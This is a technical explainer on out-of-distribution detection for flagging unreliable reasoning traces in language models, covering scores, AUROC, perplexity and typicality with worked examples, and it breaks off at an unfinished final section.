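# Detecting unreliable reasoning in language model outputs with out-of-distribution methods

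## Out-of-distribution detection and generated reasoning

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning that recognises data unlike a model's training data, or unlike another collection chosen to represent normal data. It developed around image classifiers. By 2022 researchers had adapted it to language models that summarise and translate, and since 2024 they have extended it to reasoning, the working that a model writes between a question and its final answer, usually called a "reasoning trace" or "chain of thought". A trace can be fluent throughout and still lead to a wrong answer, and a reader without the solution may not be able to tell easily. An OOD detector scores how far each output departs from normal and flags those that depart too far.

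### How a model writes a trace

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, describe a reasoning model's output as a sequence of tokens in which the prompt is followed by the reasoning trace and then the answer. The model generates the trace and the answer by the same process, so the answer depends on everything in the trace, including any errors. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a trace can be anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long.

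Many OOD methods measure what happens inside the model between one token and the next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the computation as a vector (a list of numbers) that each token carries up through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block adds information from the text up to that point, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a further calculation on that position alone. The vector a token has after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. Above the last layer sits the output layer, which turns the final hidden state into one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. If h is the final hidden state, and token v has weights w_v and a constant b_v (which many models leave out), then

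logit of v = w_v · h + b_v

probability of v = exp(logit of v) ÷ the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The second line is the softmax function. Suppose the text so far is "7 × 8 =" and the vocabulary contains only "56", "54" and "48", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different traces on different runs.

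Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three probabilities. Softmax uses only the differences between the logits and makes the probabilities sum to one, so an option can get a high probability by scoring higher than the others, even if none of them is good.

Sourav and Balwani (2026) caution in *The Tell-Tale Trace* that a model's written reasoning need not faithfully reflect its internal computation. Detectors that use the text therefore measure something different from detectors that use hidden states, even when both are applied to the same answer.

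### A score and a threshold

An image classifier for handwritten digits will output a digit even when shown a letter of the alphabet, because its only classes are the ten digits. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, traces the problem to the closed-world assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Data in the open world often come from a different distribution.

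Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise into a digit classifier and found that the average probability it gave to its chosen digit was 91%. Although useless as a measure of confidence, this probability worked fairly well for detecting noise, because real digits tended to get even higher values. A randomly chosen digit scored higher than a randomly chosen patch of noise about 90% of the time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

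Nearly every later method keeps this form. A function assigns each sample a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision:

flag x if S(x) > τ; otherwise accept it

Here a high score marks an example as suspicious. Some papers, including *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), use the opposite sign, but this makes no substantive difference. *ImageNet-OOD* also distinguishes two ways data can differ from the training set. Semantic shift introduces a new class, such as a zebra for a classifier of cats and dogs, while covariate shift changes the appearance of a familiar class, as in a pencil drawing of a cat. Reasoning has rough counterparts to both, since a question can require an unfamiliar method or present a familiar one in unfamiliar words.

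Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their score on two separate problems, predicting whether a classifier will make a mistake and detecting inputs from a different distribution. On a classifier of small photographs in ten categories, the score ranked correct cases above mistakes 93% of the time, and familiar photographs above pictures of scenes from another collection 95% of the time. The same score worked for both problems in this test, so the result leaves open whether unusual reasoning is also wrong.

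### What to compare, and with what

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, 2026) connect out-of-distribution detection to language models by treating each next-token choice as a classification, with the vocabulary as the set of classes. In their view, a classifier that gives an unknown object a known label is doing something like hallucinating. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. An ordinary classifier has thousands of classes at most, while a vocabulary can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. A large language model's training data are often proprietary, and too large to summarise even when they are not. Models also sample tokens, so the token in the text may not be the one the model rated highest.

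Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* that text generation has a further problem, because an error early in the output becomes part of the input for everything after it. Their example is a summariser trained on BBC articles that sometimes summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted".

With an image classifier the sample is obviously the image. With reasoning someone has to choose, and papers have chosen differently.

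Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection can test whether a question comes from outside the training distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a model on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and then tried to detect questions from other collections, including geometry and precalculus. Their score uses the hidden states of the model's output, but the OOD label depended only on which collection the question came from, so even a correct answer to a geometry problem counted as OOD. Ren and colleagues scored input and output separately. They averaged the final hidden states over each and compared the averages with those from the training inputs and training outputs.

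The smallest sample is a single token. Liu and colleagues score every token as the model generates it and average the scores over the output. They want to compare each hidden state with the mean of the training data, but they cannot compute that mean. They instead use the point at which the logits vary least across the vocabulary, which they calculate from the weights of the output layer. If the output layer has no bias terms, that point is zero. They therefore infer the reference distribution from the model instead of collecting data for it.

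Detection can also work at an intermediate level, the step, which is one unit of a reasoning trace such as a sentence or a numbered line. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) average the hidden states of the tokens in each step, then compare the change from one step to the next with the changes found in correct reasoning. They estimate that the error began at the first step where the difference crosses a threshold.

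The sample can also be the whole trace. The detector in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) analyzes the wording of several traces for the same prompt. For example, it checks whether hedging increases as a trace goes on and whether independent traces converge on the same vocabulary. The model's other attempts at the same question are therefore part of the baseline for what counts as normal.

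Calling a reasoning trace "out of distribution" means very little without specifying which distribution. For example, a correct geometry proof may be far from a reference set of arithmetic problems but close to the model's training data and to other correct proofs.

### Three kinds of detector, and who can run them

Detectors also differ in what their builders must supply. A training-free detector needs only the model. The simplest example is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the text's tokens. The scores of Liu and colleagues are also training-free, although one depends on the number of alternative tokens considered, which they chose separately for each dataset.

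A reference-based detector needs examples that someone regards as normal, but no examples of failure. Ren and colleagues use training data as the reference, and Wang and colleagues use MultiArith. "Normal" may mean "from the same source" or "known to be correct", and there is no particular reason to expect a detector fitted to examples from the same source to detect incorrect ones.

Supervised detectors learn from outputs labelled right or wrong. Alvarez and Baheri's detector learns from labels for individual steps. Its first version needs those labels even when it is used, so they train a second network to reproduce the first version's results from hidden states alone. Some methods are hard to classify as supervised or unsupervised. Zhang and colleagues slightly change the hidden state at the end of a trace, check whether the answer changes, and train a small network on the results. That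 stage doesn't need correctness labels, but the detector that uses the network's output may.

Detectors also differ in how much access to the model they need. Many of these methods need hidden states, which only someone running the model can extract. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) uses only the log-probabilities of the tokens in one completion. Other methods need only the text, and they don't have to run it through the model that wrote it. *Trust The Typical* (2026), which looks for harmful prompts, passes each prompt through three separate embedding models (networks that turn a passage into a vector).

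Closed commercial models give outsiders little data for detection and no access to hidden states. Microsoft's mid-2025 documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts listed token log-probabilities as unsupported for the reasoning models. The raw reasoning trace is also unavailable. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning tokens and offers a summary, Anthropic states that users never see the raw chain of thought, and Google describes its summaries as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. A text-only detector can read such a summary, but its text differs from that of the trace. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, have none of these limits, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the full trace of its own open model. Much of the published evidence therefore comes from open models, many of them small. The main tests by Liu and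 colleagues used models of three and seven billion parameters.

### Reading the results

Accuracy is a poor way to grade a detector. If 95 answers in 100 are right, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Researchers mostly report two other figures, and a small invented example shows how they work. Ten answers to maths problems, four of them wrong, have received these suspicion scores:

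| Answer | Suspicion score | Actually |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | wrong |
| B | 0.84 | wrong |
| C | 0.77 | right |
| D | 0.70 | wrong |
| E | 0.62 | right |
| F | 0.55 | right |
| G | 0.43 | right |
| H | 0.38 | wrong |
| I | 0.24 | right |
| J | 0.12 | right |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Four wrong answers and six right ones make 24 pairs. A and B each outrank all six right answers, D outranks five and H outranks two, so 19 pairs are in the correct order and the AUROC is 19/24, or 79%. Guessing gives 50%, and a figure well below that means the score tends to rank right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. AUROC needs no threshold, but it does not reflect how common errors are, which affects how many flags are false alarms.

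The false positive rate at 95% detection does need a threshold. It is the share of right answers flagged at the highest threshold that catches at least 95% of the wrong ones. With only four wrong answers, 95% means all of them, so the threshold must be low enough to catch H, which scored 0.38. That threshold also flags C, E, F and G, which are four of the six right answers, or 67%. A threshold that stopped at D would catch three errors with one false alarm, so three of the four false alarms come from catching H, the one error that looked normal. If H had scored lowest of the ten, the AUROC would have fallen only to 71%, but the false positive rate would have risen to 100%.

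Real results show the same gap. Wang and colleagues used perplexity with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to separate MultiArith from the more distant mathematics, and got a respectable AUROC of 86%. But catching 95% of the out-of-distribution questions meant also flagging 53% of the in-distribution ones.

Papers also disagree about which class is "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats normal images as positive, so its false positives are the out-of-distribution images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal ones. In the table above, accepting every right answer means accepting every score up to C's 0.77. That includes D and H, two of the four wrong answers, so the false positive rate is 50%, compared with 67% under the earlier definition. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for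 Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes studies for citing one another while switching between the two definitions without saying so. AUROC is the same under both. When the goal is to find errors, it is natural to treat faulty outputs as the positive class.

### Why researchers hoped it would catch errors

When nobody has the solution to a question, a deployed model's reasoning trace is the only evidence for judging its answer, as Hegde (2026) points out in *Detection Is Not Enough*. Hegde also notes that asking the model to assess itself can make the answer worse, and that agreement among repeated samples measures stability rather than correctness. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute when each trace is long, and Liu and colleagues add that valid solutions to one problem can differ so much that comparing them tells you little. Supervised detectors need labelled errors,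 which are hard to collect for individual steps and may not resemble the errors in the next task. OOD detection seemed to offer a way around these problems. A training-free detector needs no labelled errors and only one generated answer. A reference-based detector needs examples of normal reasoning, which are easier to gather than examples of every kind of error. Both depend on errors receiving unusual scores, but a model can also make errors that look ordinary.

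## Unusual reasoning and wrong reasoning

The case for using OOD detection on reasoning is that models reason worse on material unlike their training data, and that their outputs or hidden states on such material differ measurably from normal. On this view, a measured difference is a sign of error.

The third premise doesn't follow from the first two. Even if unfamiliar questions cause more errors and raise the score, other things can raise it too, such as the length or format of the answer, and a model can make many mistakes on familiar questions. The argument depends on two further assumptions, that high scores come mostly from unfamiliar material and that errors do too. The detector raises many false alarms if the first is false and misses many errors if the second is.

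### Four properties of a trace

A trace is unusual if it lies far from some reference distribution, such as the worked solutions in a textbook. A trace is uncertain if the model spread its probability over several possible next tokens while writing it. It is invalid if some step does not follow from the question and the earlier steps. It is wrong if its final answer is wrong. These properties often occur together, but none of them implies all the others.

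Take this problem: a cyclist rides 60 km to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 20 km/h. What is the average speed for the whole trip? The answer is 24 km/h, because the cyclist covers 120 km in five hours. Here are four possible traces:

| Trace | Next to ordinary worked solutions | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ÷ 30 = 2; 60 ÷ 20 = 3; 2 + 3 = 5; 120 ÷ 5 = 24 | usual | valid | right |
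| 30 + 20 = 50; 50 ÷ 2 = 25 | usual | invalid | wrong |
| 2/5 × 30 = 12; 3/5 × 20 = 12; 12 + 12 = 24 | unusual | valid | right |
| 60 ÷ 30 = 3; 60 ÷ 20 = 2; 3 + 2 = 5; 120 ÷ 5 = 24 | nearly usual | invalid | right |

The second trace reflects a common misconception. Both of its equations are true, but it takes a plain average of the two speeds even though the cyclist spends longer at the slower one. Averaging two numbers is correct for many other problems, so even a reference set of only correct solutions would contain many traces that look like this one.

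The third trace starts from the two distances being equal, so the cyclist spends two fifths of the time at 30 km/h and three fifths at 20 km/h. This reasoning is correct, but it never uses the 60 km, so a detector might well flag it. The fourth trace swaps the two travel times. Both divisions are wrong, but the total is still five hours, so the final answer is correct.

The table leaves out uncertainty because uncertainty depends on the model's probabilities and not on the text. A model that puts 95% of its probability on starting with "30 + 20" is confident and wrong. Another model might be split evenly between working out the outward journey first and the return journey first, which makes it very uncertain even though both options lead to the correct answer, 24.

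### Reasoning away from the training data

The first premise is hard to test on commercial models, because outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training language models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters from scratch on an artificial task. The task applies two operations to strings of letters. F1 moves each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, wrapping from Z to A, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. Given APPL and told to apply F1 and then F2, a model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

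The models got the whole output exactly right 100% of the time on pairs of operations that had appeared in training, 0.01% of the time on a new pair of familiar operations, and 0% of the time when the pair included an operation absent from training. Models trained on four-letter strings also produced no correct outputs for strings of three or five letters.

The experiment also showed that a model's intermediate steps can be right when its answer is wrong, and vice versa. When the researchers held out one repeated operation, such as F1 followed by F1, the models wrote every intermediate step correctly but got 99.99% of the answers wrong. They had followed the most similar pair from training. Models trained only on F1 then F2, and tested on F2 then F1, got every answer right and every intermediate step wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that applies them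 in the order it was trained on can still reach the correct answer. For example, it writes NCCY instead of PPLA as the intermediate step and still arrives at CCYN.

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned two existing models on the same task. On new pairs of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. But models quickly picked up the missing operations when these were added to as little as 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. A question can therefore stop being out-of-distribution after very little training, which makes it difficult for an outsider to say where a commercial model's distribution ends.

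They also give a theoretical bound. If the loss on any example lies between 0 and B, then with high probability

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × (distance between the distributions) + a term that shrinks with more training data

The distance is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. With B = 1, no training loss and a distance of 0.2, the test loss is at most about 0.4. At a distance of 0.5, the bound is 1, the maximum possible loss, so it is uninformative. The formula limits the harm a small shift can do but does not show that a large shift does any harm, so the first premise depends on the experiments for that.

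Later work is more favourable to the models. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a similar task with six symbols and five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. They then tested it on chains of up to nine operations, longer than any in training.

| Chains in training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
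|---|---|---|---|---|
| single steps only | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |

When the model had to answer without writing out the steps, the best nine-step result was 5.7%. Liang and colleagues also kept one operation out of all the multi-step training chains, so the model saw that operation only on its own. Accuracy on nine-step chains was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation.

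Their explanation is that a long chain can be new while each of its steps is familiar. If every step is right, the answer is right, so the chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the error chances at each step. With nine steps and a 1% chance of error at each, that is at most 9%. Their theorem is a version of this bound for training loss, with an extra penalty if the individual steps are unfamiliar too. The model also needs a full record of its progress. When the researchers removed the current string and the list of remaining operations from the written steps, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%.

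It isn't clear why models handled new combinations of familiar operations so badly in one experiment and so well in the other. The experiments used different models, training data and numbers of operations. The variety of the training data is a plausible explanation, since a model that sees only two operations in three different pairs can do well in training by memorising the pairs.

Either way, the first premise needs to specify whether the individual steps or the whole chain is unfamiliar. For the best model in the table, a detector that flagged every nine-step chain for being longer than the training examples would raise about nine false alarms for each error it caught.

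### Whether the departure shows

The artificial task also gives a reason to doubt the second premise. When Zhao and colleagues gave their models strings of an unfamiliar length, the models added or dropped letters so that the reasoning matched the length they were trained on. The question was out-of-distribution and the answer was wrong, but the output had the usual form. The models' hidden states might still have revealed the problem, but the experiment did not test this.

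In their position paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual detectors check whether an input produces unusual features or an uncertain prediction, and that neither is the same as checking whether it came from a different distribution. They therefore doubt that hidden states or output probabilities are a reliable way to detect such inputs. The paper covers classifiers trained only on in-distribution data, mostly image classifiers.

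In a test of feature-based detection, a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. A detector based on distance from the training features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The network gave dogs and cats nearly the same features because its training had never required it to tell them apart. Every detector relies on some assumption about what unfamiliar data look like, and this one relies on the data differing in ways that mattered for the original task.

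A model can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. A photograph containing several objects makes a classifier unsure which label to choose, even if it comes from the same collection as the training images. Detectors based on uncertainty could hardly distinguish such photographs from images of unknown classes, with an AUROC of around 60%. Li and colleagues found confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, the model also accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets.

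They think these failures have no simple fix, but some bad results have simpler causes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that gave very poor results because its "out-of-distribution" set included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

The point about uncertainty carries over directly to language models, because choosing the next token is a classification over the vocabulary. A model may be uncertain whether to write "So" or "Therefore", a choice that has no bearing on the reasoning. The point about features is probably weaker, because a large language model must learn many more distinctions than a network that sorts pictures into three classes. Li and colleagues accept that training on more varied data generally helps. But even for the largest vision model they tested, a classifier given examples of both familiar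 and unfamiliar images fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC.

### Errors that look normal

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar material would miss errors that resemble ordinary reasoning. Hegde measured how often LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an open model from 2023, makes such errors on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math word problems. The model got 72% of the test questions wrong. In 67.1% of its wrong traces, every equation was true. The model had often misread the question or chosen a mistaken plan, then done the arithmetic correctly.

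In one of these questions, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. The model multiplied 16 by 3 to get 48, subtracted 3 and then 4, doubled the result and answered $82. All four calculations are correct, but there was no reason to multiply the number of eggs laid by the number eaten.

Hegde built a detector that checks whether a trace's equations are true, whether it uses the numbers in the question, whether it computes the quantity asked for, and whether each step uses only values that were given or already worked out. The detector combines these checks with features of the wording. Although it was trained on labelled errors, its AUROC was only 74.1%. It flagged a smaller share of wrong plans (12%) than of correct traces (18.3%), and it did not flag the egg trace.

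A second test did better on these cases. It turns the trace into a formula, changes one number in the question, and checks whether the formula predicts the model's new answer. With the price changed to $5 per egg, the formula from the egg trace gave $205 but the model answered $450, so the test refuted the trace. It refuted 81.4% of the traces with wrong plans or misread questions. But it also refuted 45.5% of correct traces, largely because the model often got the altered question wrong.

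These figures come from one weak model, and a stronger one may fail differently. Hegde also notes that the detector's limits come from the evidence it uses. A wrong plan that leads to no false equations might still produce unusual hidden states.

An invalid trace can also lead to the right answer, as in the cyclist example with the swapped travel times. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* using iGSM, a synthetic set of word problems in which a program can check every step. They trained models of 124 million parameters only on valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. This rose to 7.5% with 20 operations and 31.6% with 23.

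Many of these invalid traces would be hard to spot. At 23 operations, just over half contained no mistake in grammar or arithmetic and were invalid only because they didn't fit the question, usually because they used the wrong quantity. In one problem, two quantities both equal 21, so a step that adds the wrong one still gets the right number.

The researchers also trained models on traces swapped between problems, so that each question came with the working for a different one. These models still answered 82% of in-distribution problems correctly, without ever writing a valid trace. They did well on short problems but got only 20% right on problems with 15 operations, where always answering zero would get about 15%. A model trained to answer with no trace scored 88%, so the swapped traces did not help. The models must have been solving the short problems internally while writing irrelevant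 traces.

Invalid reasoning is normal for a model like this, so a valid trace would be the outlier in a reference set built from its own outputs. Nobody would deliberately train a useful model this way, but Puduppully and colleagues found a related effect when the training traces were damaged much less. Models trained with the words scrambled in roughly the first fifth of each trace were as accurate as those trained on clean traces, even on the longer problems, and none of the traces they produced passed the check either.

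Right answers can follow invalid steps, which also affects how detectors are graded. On the 23-operation problems, a detector that identified invalid traces perfectly would flag 31.6% of the right answers. Even if every wrong answer also had an invalid trace, the detector's AUROC for detecting wrong answers would be only 84%.

### Whether a correlation is enough

A practical reply is that a flag only has to pick out traces that are wrong more often than the rest, without showing that any one of them is wrong or even out-of-distribution. On this view, uncertainty is useful if it tracks error reasonably well, even though it is a poor measure of unfamiliarity.

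Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, support half of this reply. They study image classifiers and argue that detectors used for safety should be judged by how many wrong predictions they reject. They consider OOD detection a fairly poor proxy for that goal. One of their classifiers was correct on 93.7% of ordinary images and 80.4% of somewhat brightened ones. A perfect detector of brightened images would therefore reject about four correct predictions for every wrong one.

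Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Guérin and colleagues want methods that find errors, which is the relevant goal for someone deciding whether to trust a piece of reasoning. For that goal, a good result on an OOD benchmark isn't enough, and researchers have to measure the correlation with errors directly.

If a model makes more errors on unfamiliar questions, detecting those questions helps find errors but can still miss most of them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, of which 100 are unfamiliar. It gets half of the unfamiliar ones wrong and 10% of the others, for a total of 140 errors. A perfect detector of unfamiliar questions flags 100 answers, and 50% of those are wrong, compared with 14% of answers chosen at random. But the detector misses 90 of the 140 errors, and its AUROC for errors is just 65%.

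Hegde's first detector, which checks a trace against itself, shows the same pattern in real data. At its chosen threshold, 87.6% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 72% of all answers, so a flag was informative, but the detector missed half of the errors. The reply also depends on the correlation holding on new material, which is not guaranteed. When Li and colleagues selected the features that best separated one unfamiliar collection of images from the training data, detection got worse on the other collections.

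## Likelihood and typicality

The simplest score for a trace is its perplexity, which requires only the probability that the model gave each token. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, and the trace's log-perplexity (the logarithm of its perplexity) is the average surprisal of its tokens.

An average over a long trace can hide a single mistake. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If one of those tokens is a wrong digit with a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises only to 1.16. A correct trace whose tokens all have a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25, so a detector that flags high perplexity would flag the correct trace first.

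The model may also give the mistake itself a high probability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen when a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones. The proof covers most current language models and uses the fact that changing one symbol in a very long prompt barely changes the predictions. If a model confidently copies long runs of zeros and the last zero in the prompt is changed to a 1, the model still writes a run of zeros, with nearly the same confidence. The wrong copy then has almost the same perplexity as a right one. Tests on Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend, with some noise. Veličković and colleagues were criticising the use of perplexity to choose between models, but a detector that relies on perplexity has the same problem.

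Perplexity carries some information about the reliability of real reasoning. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that removed random steps from the worked examples in a prompt. Accuracy tended to be lower when the perplexity of the generated reasoning was higher. This experiment compared prompts, though, and results for individual traces are weaker. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) reports AUROCs for perplexity from 38% to 67% across six datasets for one 8-billion-parameter model.

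The perplexity of the question is even less useful. In *LPDS* (2026), question perplexity had AUROCs of only 49% to 54% for predicting whether two models would answer correctly on three sets of problems. In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025), replacing the ordinary words in logic problems with invented ones raised the problems' perplexity from about 10 to about 30, but perplexity did not reliably predict performance.

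### The most probable sequence is not typical

A detector that flags only high perplexity treats the most probable text as the most normal. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use a biased coin to show why this can be a mistake. With a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the likeliest single sequence is all heads, but few people would call that a normal result. For ten flips:

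| Heads | Number of sequences | Probability of each | Probability together | Average surprisal per flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.60% | 0.6% | 0.511 |
| 7 | 120 | 0.18% | 21.5% | 0.632 |
| 6 | 210 | 0.12% | 25.1% | 0.673 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.08% | 20.1% | 0.714 |

In ten flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, any particular sequence with six heads is about one-fifth as likely as all heads. But there are 210 sequences with six heads, and together they have a probability of 25%.

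The entropy of a distribution is its expected surprisal. For this coin it is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.673, using natural logarithms. The typical set contains every sequence whose average surprisal is close to the entropy H:

|average surprisal − H| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.05, the typical set for ten flips contains the sequences with five, six or seven heads, which together have a probability of 67%. For 100 flips, it contains those with 48 to 72 heads, which together have a probability of about 99%. The all-heads sequence is outside the set in both cases because its average surprisal is 0.162 below the entropy, a gap larger than ε.

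### The typicality test

Image models gave researchers a practical reason to care about this. Glow, an image generator trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles (a dataset called CIFAR-10), assigns higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs. Yet the images it generates never look like house numbers. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that the house numbers are like the sequence of all heads, individually probable but outside the typical set. They proposed a test:

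1. Average the negative log-likelihood of the training examples. This average serves as an estimate of the model's entropy.
2. Take normal examples kept out of training and draw many batches of M from them, with replacement. This resampling is called the bootstrap. For each batch, compute the absolute difference between its average negative log-likelihood and the estimated entropy.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those differences, so that only about 1% of normal batches exceed it.
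4. Compute the same difference for a new batch of M examples, and flag the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

The test catches batches that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable, but much of its power comes from averaging over a batch. Suppose negative log-likelihoods average 100 for normal examples and 92 for foreign ones, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. For a single example, the threshold is about 26 from the normal average, and the test catches only 4% of foreign examples. For batches of 25, the standard deviation of the average falls to 2 and the threshold to about 5, so the test catches 92% of foreign batches.

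The real results follow the same pattern. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images, 100% of batches of ten, and about 1% of normal batches. Larger batches do not always help. PixelCNN, another image generator, was trained on pictures of clothing and gave pictures of letters almost exactly the same range of likelihoods as clothing, so the test flagged about 1% of batches of 25 letters, no better than its false alarm rate.

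Someone checking a piece of reasoning usually has one trace, so the batch size M is 1. The trace may contain thousands of tokens, but they cannot simply replace a batch, because each token comes from a new distribution that depends on all the earlier ones. A single trace may also have a high average surprisal just because its question is hard.

### What the test cannot detect

Because a score reduces each example to one number, two very different sources can produce the same distribution of scores. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proved that for any test applied to single examples, there are other distributions that it detects no better than chance. For example, suppose a machine chooses the number of heads with the same probabilities as the biased coin but always writes the heads first, as in HHHHHHTTTT.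 Its sequences have the same distribution of likelihoods as the coin's, so neither likelihood nor typicality can tell them apart. A score based on the order of the flips could, but it would fail against some other source. A detector therefore needs an assumption about what the abnormal data will look like.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also reject the typical set as an explanation for the house numbers. That explanation requires images of house numbers to be possible, though very rare, samples from the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. But nobody would expect to draw one even with unlimited samples. If house numbers are impossible under that distribution, a perfect model would give them zero likelihood, and the plain likelihood score would detect every one. On this account, the high likelihoods are model errors, and typicality tests may help because they partly correct for those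 errors. This seems the better explanation for the images. Zhang and colleagues also show that a model can generate good images and give high likelihoods to new images from its training distribution, yet still fail to detect out-of-distribution images.

The explanation does not carry over neatly to faulty reasoning, because a language model's wrong traces are draws from its own distribution, while images of house numbers come from outside the image model.

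### Typicality token by token

The ordinary typical set is also awkward to apply to language models. Its definition assumes a process that can run forever with stable statistics, whereas most language models eventually stop, and their predictions can depend on everything written so far. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues therefore define local typicality, which compares each token's surprisal with the entropy of the distribution that the model computed at that point:

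gap = −log p(chosen token) − entropy of the next-token distribution

A text is locally typical if each token's surprisal (its negative log probability) is close to the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 2 × 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.394 nats.

| Chosen token's probability | Surprisal | Gap |
|---|---|---|
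| 0.9 | 0.105 | −0.289 |
| 0.05 | 2.996 | +2.601 |

Neither choice has a gap of zero, but if the software samples according to these probabilities, the average gap is 0.9 × (−0.289) + 0.1 × 2.601 = 0. If the three tokens were equally likely, the gap would be zero whichever one was chosen, so a small gap does not mean that the model was confident.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues found that in human-written text, the gaps between each token's information content and the model's entropy clustered around zero. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) compared the information content of whole texts with the model's entropy and asked people to rate the texts. The best-rated stories had information content near the entropy, while the worst-rated tended to fall well below it. However, the raters judged fluency and naturalness, and a wrong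 solution can be both fluent and natural.

The decoding method also affects the gap. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the lowest surprisal. Entropy is the probability-weighted average of all the surprisals, so it cannot be smaller than the lowest one, and the gap in greedy text is never positive. The gap is zero only when every token with a non-zero probability is equally likely. Correct and incorrect greedy traces therefore deviate in the same direction, and a threshold set on sampled text would not suit either.

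Sampling at a low temperature has a similar but milder effect. The logits are divided by the temperature before softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower temperature concentrates them on the most likely tokens. In the example above, a temperature of 0.6 raises the chance of picking the first token from 90% to about 98%. The average gap, measured against the original probabilities, is then −0.24 instead of zero.

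### Why wrong traces look typical

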